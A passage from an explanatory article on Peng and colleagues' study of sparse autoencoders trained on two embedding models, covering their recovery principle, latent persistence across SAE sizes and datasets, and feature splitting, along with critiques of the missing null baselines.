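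An SAE usually has far fewer latents than a language model has features, so the researchers also proved what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all but the m most common features. Suppose an SAE with m latents uses the correct K and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. It then has a latent close to every feature for which

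pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. The principle also requires that no feature always comes with another, but a second version covers parent features that are active whenever one of their children is.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature is active with frequency proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. With C = 1, the guarantee then covers only the 64 most common features for an SAE with 4,096 latents, and fewer if C is larger. The theory therefore predicts the kind of result but not its size.

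### Three predictions and their results

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on two different datasets should share the features common in both. Sufficiently large SAEs should contain both parent features and their children.

Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. Both are embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, raising k from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew. They counted two latents as matching if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

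In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the latents on Gemini and 69.4% on Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When the researchers matched latents by activity instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Chance can't explain these matches, because the closest of 131,072 random directions in a space this large would typically have a similarity below 0.1. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

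The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with another seed, which gives a useful baseline for persistence.

| Latents in the SAE | Matched in an SAE of the same size with another seed | Matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, persistence across sizes is nearly as high as agreement between seeds, so most of the mismatch at that size could come from training randomness rather than from larger SAEs using different concepts.

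To compare training data, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection, on its Wikipedia-based and other datasets, and on two random groups of datasets. Between pairs of SAEs, 26% to 59% of latents matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of the variance they explain, at most 15% of directions matched, with a median of 1%.

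PCA is an easy baseline to beat, though, because its directions may not match after even a small change in the data. If many directions explain nearly the same variance, such a change can rotate PCA's directions freely among them. Most of the pairs also had training texts in common.

### How parent features split and return

Researchers have often found that several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace a broad latent in a small one, and they call this feature splitting. Peng and colleagues explain it with three atoms, "pet", "cat" and "dog", where every pet is either a cat or a dog. We can assume the directions are perpendicular and always have strength 1.

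With one latent for this family, the best direction is a mixture, 2 × pet + cat + dog. It is active on every pet but leaves a squared error of 0.5. With two latents, the SAE can use pet + cat and pet + dog. Each input then needs only one latent and the error is zero, but no latent is active on all pets. With three latents, the SAE can represent pet, cat and dog separately, but each input needs two active latents. An SAE with plenty of latents but too low a k may therefore still use the two mixtures.

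The researchers found this pattern for the first letters of English words. The table gives the share of words in each of four groups that activated the best latent for "starts with a".

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the SAE with 2,048 latents, separate latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words, and each one's decoder direction was a mixture of the broad feature and the corresponding narrow one. The largest SAE again had the broad latent, along with the narrow ones. Peng and colleagues also tested continents and countries, and the biological classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average F1 score of the best latent was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

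The dip for "a" disappeared when the smaller SAEs had the same k as the largest ones. So the splitting in this example seems to come mainly from too low a k, not from the number of latents. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 produces mixed directions.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that an optimal SAE can't have latents for both "dog" and "labrador". That proof assumes an L1 penalty, while Peng and colleagues assume a fixed limit on active latents and no penalty on their size, which helps explain why their results differ. Whether a parent feature such as "dog" keeps its own latent therefore depends on how the researcher enforces sparsity, even if the network stays the same.

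### Whether data without atoms would pass

The postulate alone rules out very little, because almost any finite set of activations satisfies it with K = 1 and one direction per text, if γ is small enough. So the evidence for atoms has to come from the predictions.

Peng and colleagues compare their SAEs with PCA, a clustering method, and SAEs that have other seeds or a fixed k. They also run simulations, all on data built from atoms. With suitable settings, 92% to 99% of latents in the simulations persisted across sizes, measured by activity, even with a stricter threshold of 0.8. They don't train SAEs on data without atoms as a null model, so it is unclear how much persistence to expect if the theory is false.

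SAE latents could match often across sizes and datasets even if the underlying feature were a circle. An SAE with eight latents could space them 45 degrees apart around the circle, starting at any angle. Each would be within 22.5 degrees of a latent in any other SAE with eight evenly spaced latents, which is a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. If the other SAE had 16 latents, the similarity would be at least 0.98. All eight latents would count as persistent across sizes and shared across datasets. If activations were sums of points from many circles of equal size, all directions in the circles' planes would have the same variance. PCA's directions would then be arbitrary and rarely match, so SAE latents would still match more often than PCA directions.

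The paper also includes a stricter count that would exclude the eight latents, because it drops every pair in which either latent has another possible partner, and each latent on the circle has at least two. Between datasets, this count was 25% to 57%, almost the same as before, so finely divided circles can't explain most of the matches. But an SAE that captured each circle with four perpendicular latents would nearly always pass this test too, because two such sets are never more than 45 degrees apart, which gives a similarity of at least 0.707, just above the threshold.

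Peng and colleagues argue that atoms can produce the same shapes that others cite as evidence for curved features. They picked 12 month-related latents from the largest Gemini SAE and looked only at how active these were on the 366 dates of a leap year. A projection of those 12 activations recovered the curved structure, and eight latents did the same for a set of colors. But Bhalla and colleagues would also expect 12 latents that divide up the year if the SAE had broken a circle into pieces. We can't use the uniqueness theorem to decide between the two accounts, because it requires every combination of K features to occur, and no date is in both January and July.

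The results on parent features need their own baseline. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 256 times as many candidates for each category as one with 512, so the best candidate may improve even if training contributed nothing. Korznikov and colleagues found that many latents with random encoder weights are easy to describe. Running the same test on random encoders of each size would show how much of the improvement comes from the number of candidates.

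The persistence and sharing results lack a null model. To provide one, SAEs of the same sizes could be trained on Gaussian noise with the embeddings' covariance and on sums of many circles. If far fewer than 70% of latents persisted in those SAEs, the case for atoms would be much stronger, at least for embedding models. Peng and colleagues have yet to test their predictions on the residual stream, where most of the SAEs and crosscoders in this debate operate.
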